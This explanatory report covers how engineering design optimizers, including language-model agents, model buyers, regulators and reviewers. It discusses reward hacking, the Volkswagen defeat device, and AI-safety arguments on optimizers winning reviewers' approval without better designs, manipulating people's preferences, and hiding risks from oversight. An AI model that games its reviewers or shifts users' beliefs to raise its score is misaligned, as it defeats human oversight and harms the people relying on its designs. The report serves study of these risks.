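# When engineering design optimizers begin modeling the people who deploy their designs

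## What a design optimizer is and how people enter its problem

Engineering design optimization uses computer search to choose the dimensions, materials or settings of a product. An engineer describes the product as a list of numbers and states what makes one version better than another and what no version may do. A program then tries many combinations and returns the best it finds. Engineers use this to design aircraft wings, buildings, circuits and chemical processes. A design optimizer is any program that does this, whether a classical numerical solver or an agent built on a language model. A language model is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text, and an agent built on one can write files and run software.

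Much of design optimization deals only with physical quantities and costs. But a finished design has no effect until people or institutions approve, buy, install and live with it. This report calls them deployers. Reviewers are the deployers who judge a design before anyone builds or releases it. If the objective includes sales, ratings or approvals, a search can score better by predicting what deployers will do, and under some conditions by changing what they believe or want. Researchers disagree about when an optimizer moves from predicting people to changing them, and about how dangerous that is.

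### The parts of a design problem

Take a flat steel bar that has to carry a pull of 10,000 newtons, about the weight of one tonne. Its length is one meter and its width 50 millimeters, and the engineer leaves only the thickness *t* open. Thickness is then the design variable. The objective is the bar's mass, which should be as small as possible. The constraint is that the stress, meaning the pull divided by the area of the cross-section, may not exceed 100 newtons per square millimeter. The simulator is whatever computes mass and stress for a given thickness: two lines of arithmetic for the bar, hours of computation for many real parts. The textbook *Engineering Design Optimization* (2022) puts all such problems into one standard form:

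minimize *f*(*x*), with each *x* between a lower and an upper bound, subject to *g*(*x*) ≤ 0

For the bar, *f* is the mass and *g* is 10,000/(50*t*) − 100. A thicker bar has less stress and more mass, so the best bar is the thinnest one that is strong enough. It is 2 millimeters thick and weighs about 0.8 kilograms.

Now suppose the engineer forgets to require a positive thickness. At minus 1 millimeter, the formula gives a stress of minus 200, which satisfies the limit, and a negative mass, which is lower than that of any real bar. *Engineering Design Optimization* uses negative thickness to explain why bounds matter. It also warns more generally that optimizers exploit any weakness in the formulation or the model, giving the engineer the "right answer to the wrong question". AI researchers call this reward hacking, which means achieving a high score on the measured objective in a way its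 designers did not intend. The textbook's remedy is human judgment. Engineers look at the result, find what they left out, rewrite the problem and run the optimization again.

Optimizers differ in how they pick the next design to try. Gradient-based methods compute how the objective and constraints change with each variable and step in the direction of improvement, which lets them handle many variables at once. Evolutionary methods alter existing designs at random and keep the better ones. Bayesian methods fit a statistical model to the designs simulated so far and use it to choose which design to simulate next, which helps when simulations are slow. Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule for choosing the next action, by rewarding sequences of actions that turn out well. Language-model agents read the problem and past results, reason about them in text, edit the design and run the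 simulator again.

The last kind is new and already competitive. *AutoEnergyDesign* (Buonanno, Fabozzi and Valenti, 2026) compared language-model agents with three classical methods for designing the energy system of one office building. The agents came within 1 percent of the best known design after a median of 18 to 27.5 simulations, depending on the model. The only classical method that got that close was an evolutionary one, which took a median of 192 simulations. *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (Starostina, Hermann and colleagues, November 2026) reported an agent that redesigned a stent, a far more detailed object.

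A gradient-based solver works only on the numbers in the problem, while a language model can also draw on whatever its training text contained about customers, inspectors and examiners, and often has tools that reach beyond the design variables. Buonanno and colleagues told their agent not to read or modify the simulator, but they call this rule a convention because nothing technical stopped the agent from opening the file. They checked the records of each run afterwards.

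### Five ways people can enter

A human model is any part of an optimizer that predicts how people will judge or respond, whether the optimizer learned it or an engineer typed it in as a formula. The term comes from the essay *Thoughts on Human Models*, by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, which is mainly about models learned from what people say, do and approve of. A home heat pump, an electric machine that moves heat from the outside air into the house, shows how extensive such models can be.

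The simplest design optimization problems don't include people. *An end-to-end differentiable transient vapor-compression framework for automated machine sizing* (Yang, 2026) computes the compressor size, expansion valve opening and number of heat-exchanger tubes from a stated heating or cooling load. The program rejects any design whose refrigerant would leave the compressor above 115 °C. *Optimization of circuitry arrangements for heat exchangers using derivative-free optimization* (2017) searches for the best refrigerant route through the tubes, using only thermal criteria.

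Two borderline examples also belong here. The study by Buonanno and colleagues represents office workers as a year of hourly demand for electricity, heat and cooling, derived from measured consumption. No design that the agent proposes changes that demand. A regulator can also appear as a fixed limit. Cox (2026) explains in *Why MCS 020 raises the bar for heat pump design* that since 28 May 2026 a single UK noise standard has determined whether a heat pump qualifies for permitted development, which needs no planning application. An optimizer can meet that standard by keeping predicted noise under the limit, without predicting what the regulator will do.

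People enter the optimizer's problem directly when the objective is how many households will buy the product. *Simulating the deep decarbonisation of residential heating* (2017) explains why they need to be included: households differ in their preferences and perceptions, so their combined choices differ from what a least-cost calculation would select. The simplest way to include them is to represent their response with a fixed formula, usually the logit. It multiplies each of a product's features by a weight, adds the results into a single attractiveness score *u*, and sets the probability of purchase to *e^u*/(1 + *e^u*), which rises smoothly from zero to one as *u* increases. For a heat pump, the features might be price, running cost and noise. *Environmental impact assessment for climate change policy* (2017) describes a model that tests climate policies rather than designs products,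 but it uses a similar formula, in which the choice between two heating technologies is an S-shaped function of the difference in perceived cost. *Exact Logit-Based Product Design* (2021) uses a logit formula as the objective and finds the product with the largest predicted market share. In one example, a sensible-looking product wins a share of 0.563, while the optimal product wins 0.705. Both shares are predictions from the formula, so they are only as reliable as its weights.

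The weights can be estimated from data instead of guessed. *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026) does this in one of its benchmarks, a logit model of whether a household installs solar panels. The decision depends on the system's lifetime financial return, how many neighbors already have one, and the household's own tastes. A heat pump maker could estimate its weights from sales records. Estimated weights usually predict better than guesses, but they introduce a new kind of error that the search can exploit. If buyers of one casing color happened to live in rich districts, the fitted model may attribute their purchases to the color, and an optimizer will then choose that color for every unit, just as it chose the negative thickness.

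So far the design has not affected the weights, but it does if the optimizer also chooses the brochure, the wording on the label or the messages in the heat pump's app. The consumer organization Which? surveyed 1,004 UK homeowners who had rejected a heat pump or were undecided about one. Three quarters said an installer certification scheme would reassure them, after having it explained to them. Such reassurance raises the probability of purchase without any change to the machine. It may be fully deserved, but undeserved reassurance raises the probability in the same way. Messages can also change what people want. An app that persuades a household to be content with a cooler living room improves the satisfaction rating just as a better compressor would.

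*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this situation mathematically. In the model, θ stands for a person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action of the system changes the outside world and may also change θ, and the person's score for an outcome depends on which θ they judge it from. If the objective includes scores given after θ changes, the system can do better by moving the person into a state that is easier to satisfy. The paper also shows that the mathematics alone cannot determine whether such influence is bad, because the same equations can describe either manipulation or welcome help.

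Finally, an optimizer may predict reviewers, so that the design passes. It then maximizes the chance of approval given what the reviewer sees, which can be much less than the whole design. European heat pump testing is a mild example, with a laboratory procedure as the reviewer. According to ECOS's *The compensation method for heat pumps* (2025), the standard test bypasses the heat pump's control software and uses compressor settings that the manufacturer supplies for each test condition and the laboratory cannot check. ECOS warns that manufacturers may optimize these settings for the test, and it estimates that energy efficiency in the test and at home could differ by around 10 percent. ECOS is a campaign group arguing for a different test, and it does not document any manufacturer exploiting the procedure this way. But others also treat the weakness as real. BAM, Germany's federal institute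 for materials testing, has developed a method in which the heat pump's own controller has to respond to a simulated building, and the European Commission (2025) opened a consultation on revised heater rules meant to reflect newer testing methods.

### Information, use and influence

Arguments about human models often fail to distinguish whether an optimizer has information about people, whether it uses that information, and whether it gains by influencing them. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) provides tools for separating these questions. It uses a causal influence diagram, a graph that shows which variables a decision affects and which of those affect the objective, to work out what the best possible decision rule would do.

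Information has value if the best attainable score is higher with it than without it. In one of their examples, a university predicts applicants' grades, and gender has no bearing on grades, so a predictor that receives each applicant's gender can't improve its score by using it. Similarly, a heat pump optimizer that minimizes electricity use for a fixed heating load can't improve its score by using a customer survey.

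An optimizer has a response incentive to use a variable when every optimal decision rule changes its decision as that variable changes. For example, an optimizer might learn from a survey that buyers hate noise and therefore pick a slower fan. It uses information about people but doesn't change their dislike of noise.

Everitt and colleagues call an incentive to influence a variable an instrumental control incentive. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) explains that it is called instrumental because controlling the variable is a means to a higher score. In Everitt and colleagues' example, a system recommends posts and earns its score from clicks. Its designers want it to adapt to each user's interests, but polarizing posts could also change the user's opinions and make the clicks more predictable. Both ways of getting clicks use much the same knowledge of the user. The graph distinguishes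 them because only the second has a path from the post through a changed opinion to the score.

Influencing people can improve an optimizer's score even if no engineer wrote a human model. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system learning from rewards learns how users change as part of learning its environment. An app tuned by trial and error on satisfaction ratings could therefore end up with messages that lower users' expectations, though nobody included expectations in the problem. But an incentive is a property of the best possible decision rule, so a weak or short search may never find the route through people that the graph allows.

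An optimizer's gain from influencing its reviewers matters most for catastrophic risk, because human review is one of the main safeguards on what powerful AI systems design. *Thoughts on Human Models* describes a hypothetical advanced system that plans the public transport of a new city. Its developers first run it on invented city data and study the plans, along with the system's supporting arguments and measurements. If these look sound, they run it on the real city and build the result. This protects the city only as long as approval is a reliable sign of quality. If the system scores better whenever reviewers approve, and can win approval without improving the plan, their approval becomes weaker evidence. Misleading the reviewer of a heat pump design leads to a higher bill. The result could be catastrophic for designs whose failure could kill many people or could not be undone, such as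 a control system for a national power grid or the next generation of AI. Physical tests and gradual rollouts offer some protection that does not depend on anyone's opinion, but people still choose the tests and read the results.

There are four views on when optimizers begin modeling people and what to do about it. The first is that predicting buyers and regulators is ordinary good engineering, and that a design process that ignores them produces machines nobody installs. Kumar and Garrabrant argue instead for keeping optimizers ignorant of people where possible, so that human approval stays an independent check. A third view, which fits the work of Everitt and colleagues, is that the danger comes from objectives and feedback that reward changing people, and that knowledge of people is not the deciding factor. The fourth is that sufficiently capable optimizers will model their reviewers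 whatever the task, because reasoning about who grades the work, and how, helps with almost any graded work.

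## The view that modeling buyers and regulators is ordinary good engineering

A heat pump saves energy only if somebody installs it. Engineers who hold this view therefore treat a demand forecast as one more calculation that a design problem needs, like the stress in a steel bar.

### How demand entered the objective

George Hazelrigg gave this idea a formal basis in *A Framework for Decision-Based Engineering Design* (1998). His approach, called decision-based design, treats design as decision making, so theories from economics and operations research apply to it. The framework also requires design decisions to account for the product's whole life cycle. Its axioms exclude some popular methods, including Quality Function Deployment, in which a team scores customers' wishes on a chart and converts the scores into engineering targets.

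Decision-based design also addresses an old problem, how to trade off competing goals. A designer who wants a machine to be light, quiet and cheap has to decide how much extra weight a quieter fan justifies, and physics doesn't determine the answer. Wassenaar and Chen (2003), in *An Approach to Decision-Based Design With Discrete Choice Analysis for Demand Modeling*, criticized methods that weigh several criteria and proposed a single one, the economic benefit to the producer. The right balance between weight and noise then depends on buyers, because profit depends on what they will pay for a lighter or quieter machine. Revenue and production cost both depend on the number of units sold, so computing profit requires a demand forecast. Wassenaar and Chen obtained theirs from discrete choice analysis, a family of statistical methods for estimating how people choose among distinct options, and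 applied it to the design of an electric motor.

The usual formula is again the logit. For one product that people can either buy or leave, it gives:

share = exp(*u*) / (1 + exp(*u*))

The share is the fraction of potential buyers who choose the product, and exp(*u*) means *e^u*. The score *u* measures how attractive the product is compared with buying nothing, which is scored at zero. Since exp(0) is 1, buying nothing contributes the 1 in the denominator. Buyers also have reasons that no modeler observes. The formula treats these as random, so the share rises gradually with *u* instead of jumping from nobody to everybody. At *u* = 0, half the potential buyers buy. When several products are on sale, each adds its own exp(*u*) to the denominator, so they compete for the same buyers.

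### Two heat pumps and two objectives

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a manufacturer can build one of two heat pumps, A or B. B costs more to buy but less to run. Buyers consider only the first three years of running cost, so they value a pump at *u* = 11.4 − (price + 3 × yearly running cost)/1,000.

| | Heat pump A | Heat pump B |
|---|---|---|
| Price | £9,000 | £10,000 |
| Running cost per year | £800 | £600 |
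| Cost over 15 years, undiscounted | £21,000 | £19,000 |
| Cost as buyers count it | £11,400 | £11,800 |
| *u* | 0 | −0.4 |
| Predicted share | 50% | 40% |

An optimizer that minimizes lifetime cost picks B. If the engineer changes the objective to maximizing adoption and leaves the machines and the physics the same, it picks A, even though A costs each buyer £2,000 more over its lifetime.

The objective still needs to include demand, because lifetime cost alone can also favor the worse design. Suppose that keeping the old boiler would cost a household £25,000 over the same 15 years. Out of 1,000 households, 500 would buy A and save £4,000 each, for a total of £2 million, while 400 would buy B and save £6,000 each, for a total of £2.4 million. B does more good despite selling less. If the old boiler would cost £35,000, the totals are £7 million for A and £6.4 million for B, so A does more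 good. Nobody can tell which case applies without a demand forecast. The argument that an unsold product does no good therefore supports maximizing benefit per buyer times number of buyers, rather than adoption alone, even though adoption is easier to measure.

The result also depends on a single estimate of how many years of running costs buyers count. B costs £1,000 more and saves £200 a year, so buyers who count more than five years will prefer it. An optimizer that also wrote the sales brochure could raise sales of B by getting buyers to count more years, but it would then be influencing their choice rather than predicting it.

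### From a survey to a product

Michalek, Feinberg and Papalambros (2004), in *An Optimal Marketing and Engineering Design Model for Product Development*, used the method to produce a complete design for a household scale with a dial from real survey answers. They asked 184 people fifty questions online, each about which of three scales the person would choose, if any. From the answers they estimated how much each price and each feature, such as the size of the numbers on the dial, added to *u*. They also took three scales apart and wrote a mechanical model with 14 design variables and eight constraints.

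The method then alternated between two searches. One chose the price and features that would earn the most, and the other looked for the buildable scale closest to those features. Each search used the other's latest results, and the process repeated until the two matched. The result was a scale priced at $26.41, with *u* = 0.362, a predicted share of 58.95 percent and a predicted profit of about $68 million. According to Michalek and colleagues, the expanded version of the study, *Linking Marketing and Engineering Product Design Decisions via Analytical Target Cascading* (2005), showed that this method works better than settling the marketing first and the engineering afterwards.

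Profit is a different objective from adoption. Using the weights in the 2004 paper, the same scale priced at $10 would win about 83 percent of buyers but earn only about $28 million.

The forecast behind these figures has weak support. The respondents came from online newsgroups and from engineering and business courses at one university, yet they represented a market of five million people in which the maker had no competitor. Michalek and colleagues also left out qualities that are hard to measure or that buyers can hardly judge before use, such as whether the scale is easy to clean. That is reasonable in a model of purchases, but a search that maximizes purchases then doesn't take ease of cleaning into account. The same applies to durability and safety wherever buyers cannot see them in the shop.

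Modeling buyers is common practice. In *Predicting "Design Gaps" in the Market*, Hauser and Burnap (2018) estimate that conjoint analysis, the survey technique behind the scale, is used more than 18,000 times a year. They also explain that a search that maximizes preference without engineering and cost limits arrives at the "million-dollar car", which everyone would want but no company could sell. Later methods fit the search more closely to the individual buyer. In *Form + Function*, Kang, Ren and colleagues (2019) built an online survey that redraws a three-dimensional car after each answer, moving toward the shape the respondent prefers while measuring how much they would sacrifice in price and fuel economy to get it.

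### Regulators as part of the problem

An optimizer can represent a regulator as a fixed limit, such as the British noise standard for heat pumps. When the penalty for breaking a rule is a known sum, the optimizer can also include it as a cost to find whether complying is cheaper than paying the penalty.

*A Study of Fuel Efficiency and Emission Policy Impact* (Michalek, Papalambros and Skerlos, 2004) simulated carmakers under the US fuel-economy standards, which set a minimum average mileage for each maker's fleet. The standard was 27.5 miles per gallon, and the fine was $55 per car for each mile per gallon below it. Each maker chose engine size, gearing and price to maximize profit, and the makers kept adjusting these choices until none could increase its profit by a further change.

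The simulated makers broke the fuel-economy standard and paid the fines, because a maker that complied would have lost customers to rivals with larger engines. In the demand formula, a car that reaches 60 miles per hour in nine seconds instead of ten is worth about $870 more to a buyer, many times the fine for falling one mile per gallon short. When Michalek and colleagues doubled the fine, fuel economy rose while car prices and total fines fell, because a maker with a smaller engine now risked losing fewer customers to its rivals. Under a different rule, which set a quota of 40 percent diesel cars and charged makers $1,000 for each gasoline car over the limit, the makers built exactly 40 percent diesels.

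Many real carmakers instead treated compliance with the standard as mandatory. Michalek and colleagues attribute this partly to consequences outside their model, such as damage to a company's reputation and its relations with government. A search that used their model to design an actual car would have selected a design that violated the standard, because the model included little about the regulator beyond the fine.

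Regulators also need to model how designers will respond, because otherwise they can set a standard too low or too high to work. Shiau, Michalek and Hendrickson (2009) calculated that at 2007 fuel prices the fuel economy standards were too low to affect vehicle design, and Shiau (2010) found that automakers may also fail to improve fuel economy when the standard is very high. According to Whitefoot, Fowlie and Skerlos (2017), the regulators who set the US standards did not consider that automakers can give up acceleration to save fuel.

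A rule can also push designs in a direction regulators did not intend. The reformed US standards base each vehicle's target on its footprint, the rectangle between its wheels, and larger vehicles face easier targets. Whitefoot and Skerlos (2012) simulated carmakers that could change their vehicles' dimensions and found that, under most assumptions about buyers, the rule gives carmakers an incentive to make vehicles bigger. A carmaker that does this obeys the law and deceives no one, but some of the intended fuel savings are lost. In AI research terms, this is reward hacking, with the regulation as the objective.

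In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the official emissions test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running. The software ran the full emission controls during the test but reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Regulators call such software a defeat device. It contained a small model of the regulator, a rule for telling whether the car was being tested. Researchers at West Virginia University began to expose the scheme when they drove the cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments.

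People devised this, but a design optimizer could also find it. It would need an objective that combined laboratory emissions with performance and cost on the road, and design variables that included control software with access to the steering angle. Lower emissions in the test and better performance outside it would then both raise the score, and no term in the objective would identify the combination as fraud. ECOS's complaint about heat pump tests concerns a milder form of the same loophole.

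Supporters of decision-based design can condemn the defeat device without giving up their view. The simulated carmakers that paid fines gave the regulator true mileage figures, whereas Volkswagen's software worked by falsifying test results. But an engineer has to write that distinction into the optimization problem, for instance as a constraint that the product behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested.

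### Language models as customers

Surveys are slow and expensive, and a search may require opinions on thousands of designs. Companies have therefore begun to replace respondents with synthetic consumers, which are language models that answer as a customer would.

The most favorable evidence comes from *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025), a study by the consultancy PyMC Labs and the consumer goods company Colgate-Palmolive. The researchers had 57 surveys in which a total of 9,300 people had rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to buy a new personal care product. They gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both now well behind the frontier, the picture of the product and each respondent's age, income and similar details.

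When Maier and colleagues asked the models for a number, the models nearly always gave a 3, while most people had given a 4 or a 5. So they asked for a short written answer instead, and a second program compared its meaning with five reference sentences, one for each point on the scale. The program spread the rating over the five points according to how close each sentence was. This produced realistic spreads of ratings and ranked the products well. The correlation between the synthetic and human average ratings was about 90 percent of the correlation between two halves of the human panels, measured over 2,000 splits.

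Another of their experiments is important for anyone who wants to optimize against such a panel. When they left out the personal details, the spread of Gemini's ratings matched the human spread even more closely, but the ranking score fell from 92 to 50 percent, meaning the panel was worse at predicting which product people preferred.

Xuan, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *Your Reviews Replicate You*, built "digital twins" of 200 active members of a Reddit forum about computer monitors. Each twin is a language model that looks up the member's own posts, of which they collected up to 1,000 per person, before it answers. To test the twins, they found 163 reviews in which a member had stated a preference between two options, such as two types of panel, and had the twin predict that preference with access only to earlier posts. They report that 87.73 percent of the predictions were correct, although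 their own count of 149 out of 163 would make 91.4 percent. Either figure is far above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

The twins then made 3,200 choices between complete monitors, from which Xuan and colleagues derived the best design, a 34-inch ultrawide OLED screen with 4K resolution and a 240-hertz refresh rate. Nobody asked the 200 members whether they agreed. Price was not among the features, so the twins never had to weigh a better monitor against a higher price. They also had no measurable preference for the ultrawide shape. Its estimated weight was 0.033, with a standard error of 0.042, and it went into the best design because the estimate was positive.

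Results for visual design are much worse. In *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences*, Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026) compared simulated votes with the results of 29 tests that organizations had run on real users. The tests had 2,073 participants and 78 tasks in which people picked their favorite among several designs, mostly for websites and apps. GPT-4.1, given the same images and a description of the audience, agreed with people on the most popular design in 53 percent of the tasks, and the newer GPT-5.2 did so in 65 percent. Detailed descriptions of the audience made no difference. The simulated votes were usually spread too evenly, so designs looked about equally good when people had a clear favorite. The reasons the models gave were often generic praise.

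Both sides have an interest in their result. Maier and colleagues include a consultancy and one of its potential customers, while Kuric and colleagues work for UXtweak, a company that sells research with human participants. But the findings are compatible. Ranking product concepts by average appeal is a coarser task than choosing among several versions of one screen, where the choice depends on small visual differences. France and Albinsson (2026), in *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models*, compared models with 173 students describing five American cities and found a similar split. The broad themes overlapped, but the style and the sources of variety differed. This pattern is a problem for a design optimizer, because a search that is nearly finished compares designs that differ only slightly.

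### What a search does with a mistaken forecast

A demand forecast for one product may be too high or too low. A search compares many forecasts and keeps the highest, so it favors designs whose appeal the model overestimates. If 100 designs would each win exactly half the market, and the model's errors are random with a standard deviation of five percentage points, the highest forecast will be about 62 percent on average. With 10,000 designs, it will be about 69 percent. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, and it gets worse as the search becomes more thorough.

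Random errors mainly produce disappointment, since in this example the chosen design is as good as any other. Systematic errors change the design, as in the earlier example of the heat pump's casing color. Adding synthetic consumers doesn't help when one language model answers for all of them, because they share its mistakes. The small standard errors that Xuan and colleagues report for most features show that the twins were consistent, not that they were right about people. The false balance that Kuric and colleagues found would lead a search for profit to choose the cheapest version, because buyers would seem not to care which one they got.

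More accurate sales predictions don't always lead to better designs. In *Should Optimal Designers Worry About Consideration?*, Long and Morrow (2015) simulated car buyers who first rule out whole body styles and then compare the remaining cars. The buyers' rules came from a survey of 874 people, only 10 percent of whom would consider a minivan. An ordinary logit model assumes that enough of one quality can make up for any lack of another, so an optimizer using it will try to attract the other 90 percent with better mileage or a lower price. Long and Morrow fitted several demand models to the simulated sales and let an optimizer design cars with each. Some models that predicted sales fairly well led to poor designs, and a model with less predictive power sometimes led to more profitable ones.

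Ren and Scott (2018), in *Adaptive Questionnaires for Direct Identification of Optimal Product Design*, explain how this can happen. They divide all possible buyer preferences into regions, each containing the preferences for which the same product is the most profitable. Whether an estimate falls in the right region matters much more than how close it is to the truth. In the heat pump example, with adoption as the objective, the border between regions is at five years of running cost. If buyers actually count three years and a survey puts the figure at one, the estimate is badly wrong, but the maker still chooses A. Ren and Scott therefore designed a questionnaire that takes engineering limits and costs into account and includes only questions that help to decide between products. In their case study, it identified the best product more reliably than a standard questionnaire that gave better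 estimates of preferences.

Engineers have ordinary remedies for the rest. Michalek and colleagues noticed that their demand formula rewarded acceleration and ignored top speed, so a search could have given up a lot of top speed for slightly better acceleration. They checked afterwards that every optimized car could reach 110 miles per hour and follow the standard driving cycle, and all of them passed. The equivalent check for demand is to show the finished candidates to real customers before building anything. The first view is strongest here, since buyers who dislike a product can refuse it, and the maker finds out. The check works only while the customers' answers are kept out of the search. Once those answers become the next objective, the optimizer begins to select designs for whatever the customers, like the demand formula, tend to overrate.

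## The view that design optimizers should be kept ignorant of people

Keeping customers' answers out of the search is a narrow precaution. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar of the AI company DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the AI safety nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute extend it to everything an advanced AI system knows about people. They want researchers to work more on systems that are useful without any human model, while continuing to work on systems that rely on one.

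Supporters of this view distinguish what people would want after careful thought from the procedures people use to judge whether they are getting it, such as voting yes or no on a description. A model of people predicts the results of those procedures. An optimizer could learn to predict a planning committee's votes almost perfectly without learning whether residents will be able to get to work. A search for the plan with the most votes will then exploit any difference between what wins votes and what people would want after careful thought.

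### What approval is worth

Kumar and Garrabrant's main example is an AI system that plans a new city's public transport. Suppose its plans for invented cities, including deliberately strange ones, look sensible. Whether this should reassure the developers depends largely on whether the system has a human model. A system without one has no direct way to aim at approval, so if its plan looks good to reviewers, that is most likely because the plan is good. A system with a human model may have found plans that please the reviewers more than they serve the city.

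An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 plans are good, and reviewers approve 90 percent of the good plans and 10 percent of the bad ones. Now suppose the system tailors its plans to the reviewers, which raises the approval rate for bad plans to 60 percent.

| | Plans not fitted to reviewers | Plans fitted to reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Good plans approved | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
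| Bad plans approved | 90 of 900 | 540 of 900 |
| Share of approved plans that are good | 50% | 14% |

By Bayes' rule, approval multiplies the odds that a plan is good by the ratio of the approval rate for good plans to the rate for bad ones. The odds start at 1 to 9. In the first column, good plans are nine times as likely to pass as bad ones, so the odds become even. In the second column, they are only 1.5 times as likely to pass, so the odds become 1 to 6. If bad plans passed as often as good ones, approval would carry no information. Reviewers in the second column would have trouble noticing the problem, because they would approve 63 percent of the plans instead of 18 percent, and the system would seem to have improved.

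Supporters of decision-based design could answer that a system that understands people will also propose better plans. It may, but the improvement would have to be large. When bad plans pass review 60 percent of the time, the share of proposals that are good would have to rise from 10 percent to 40 percent before an approved plan again had an even chance of being good. The reviewers also couldn't confirm the improvement by reviewing more plans, because the system may have learned to exploit their judgment. They would need evidence that does not depend on their opinion, such as passenger counts on a trial line.

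Kumar and Garrabrant expect the system to fool people only to the extent that a bad plan that looks good is easier to produce than a good plan. This is hardly true of a steel bar, because a reviewer can recompute the stress in a minute. It is more plausible for a transport network, because nobody can check the passenger forecasts until years after construction.

Kumar and Garrabrant say the developers need an independent audit. They express independence in terms of mutual information, a measure of how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The more a system's plans depend on a model of human judgment, the more mutual information there is between the plans and the audit, and the less the audit adds. They compare this to a student who studies only past exams, whose grade increasingly reflects skill at exams rather than knowledge of the subject.

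The measure is too broad if taken literally, because any good transport plan suits people's preferences and therefore contains information about them. A plan damages the audit only if it depends on the mistakes reviewers make.

### Pressure from inside and outside the optimizer

Removing the optimizer's model of people doesn't remove all the pressure toward plans that reviewers will approve. When reviewers find a flaw, the developers reject the plan, change the system and try again until a plan passes. Over many rounds, this favors versions of the system whose flaws the reviewers miss.

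Suppose the developers have 200 versions of the system, none with a human model, and that 10 percent of each version's plans are good. Reviewers approve 90 percent of the good plans from every version. They approve 10 percent of the bad plans from half of the versions, but 60 percent of the bad plans from the other half, which happen to draw tidier maps. Each version submits one plan, and the developers keep the versions whose plans are approved. On average, they keep 18 of the first 100 versions and 63 of the 100 that draw tidier maps. The versions whose bad plans are more likely to mislead reviewers now make up 78 percent of those kept, although no version contained any information about reviewers.

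Kumar and Garrabrant call this outer-loop optimization. They consider it weaker than in-loop optimization, in which the system itself searches for what people will approve, partly because in-loop optimization happens more often. A team might debug a system a few dozen times, while an optimizer that contains a model of the reviewers can score thousands of plans against it before anyone sees one. Much of this difference would disappear if a company automated its reviewing and debugging, so experiments on outer loops are a better guide to their strength than a general rule.

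### From predicting people to manipulating them

Kumar and Garrabrant expect human models to weaken other safeguards too. Knowing which loopholes people overlook and how they react would help a system that tried to hide its activities or break into a secure computer. Kumar and Garrabrant write that "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space", meaning that a small change could turn a system that predicts people accurately into one that uses its predictions to manipulate them.

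For example, a transport optimizer might learn that reviewers read the summary of a plan carefully and skim the appendices. It could use this knowledge either to put the main risks in the summary or to hide them in an appendix.

A programming error could also produce such a change. In Kumar and Garrabrant's toy example, the objective has the wrong sign, so the system minimizes what it should maximize. A system meant to solve abstract puzzles would become bad at them, while one whose objective describes what people value would search for what they value least. They also worry that a detailed simulation of a person might be able to suffer. Another worry is that a system that predicts goal-directed people might develop goal-directed parts of its own, although they think it only slightly more likely to do so than other systems.

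They do not present these arguments as decisive, but they conclude that developers should decide early whether to use human models. Their reasons are that a human model is worth having only if it is very good, and that if human models are a bad idea, it is best to have none.

### STEM AI

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes how developers might build such a system, which he calls STEM AI. They would train a model only on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, which are methods for working out what a neural network is computing, to make sure that the model isn't computing anything unrelated to those problems. Without complex models of human behavior, it would be much less able to trick its developers.

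Hubinger did not think the training alone would make the model safe. A highly capable problem solver may seek resources because they help with almost any problem, and this could bring it into conflict with people. Even a model that considers only its own problems could build a second model that considers the outside world. He thought developers might address these risks by preventing the model from running any search of its own, or by making sure every such search is myopic, meaning it optimizes only the immediate result. He hoped both would be easier without human models.

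A STEM AI could still be extremely valuable, for instance by helping to cure major diseases. But it could not help make other AI systems safe, because that requires thinking about people and what they want. Hubinger warned that its inventions might make advanced AI much easier to build without making it any safer.

### Traces of people in technical tasks

Kumar and Garrabrant raise several objections to their own proposal, including that even a technical task contains information about the people who set it. If a transport brief requires a stop within 400 meters of every home, the optimizer can infer that residents dislike long walks.

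In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) showed that a program can infer preferences even from the state of a room. In their simulation, a robot has to reach a purple door, and a vase stands in the way. The instructions don't mention the vase, but a person named Alice has been walking around the room and the vase is still intact. For each set of preferences Alice might have, the program calculates how likely she would be to leave the room that way, across all the routes she could have taken. It then picks the preferences that make this state most likely. The robot infers that Alice cares about the vase and walks around it. In another simulation, the robot had no stated goal, but it inferred from two apples in a previously empty basket that it should harvest more.

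The robot's programmers told it how the room worked and which features could matter, such as the number of broken vases. It still broke a vase that was nowhere near Alice's route, because it could learn nothing about that vase from her behavior. More capable systems may need less help from their programmers.

A defender of ignorance can reply that such traces are mostly about users. The 400-meter rule reveals something about passengers but almost nothing about the errors reviewers overlook, and the audit depends on keeping information about those errors out of the search. *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (2021) gives a reason to doubt that developers can separate the two kinds of information. The things people make also show how they reason and which concepts come naturally to them, and a system can use this to predict which answers they would give. The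 essay compares the strategy to "security through obscurity", which protects something by keeping a fixed set of facts secret. Here the facts would have to stay hidden from a system that keeps getting better at inferring them.

Developers can make a model ignorant of a narrow subject. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical material from the training text of language models while keeping biology. Their largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th as much computing power, and it did no better than guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. It did not do noticeably worse in biology and other subjects. The method also worked better on larger models, which is encouraging for applying it to advanced systems.

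In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered their models' training data to remove biology that could be relevant to weapons. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach them the missing knowledge, and their other abilities did not measurably decline.

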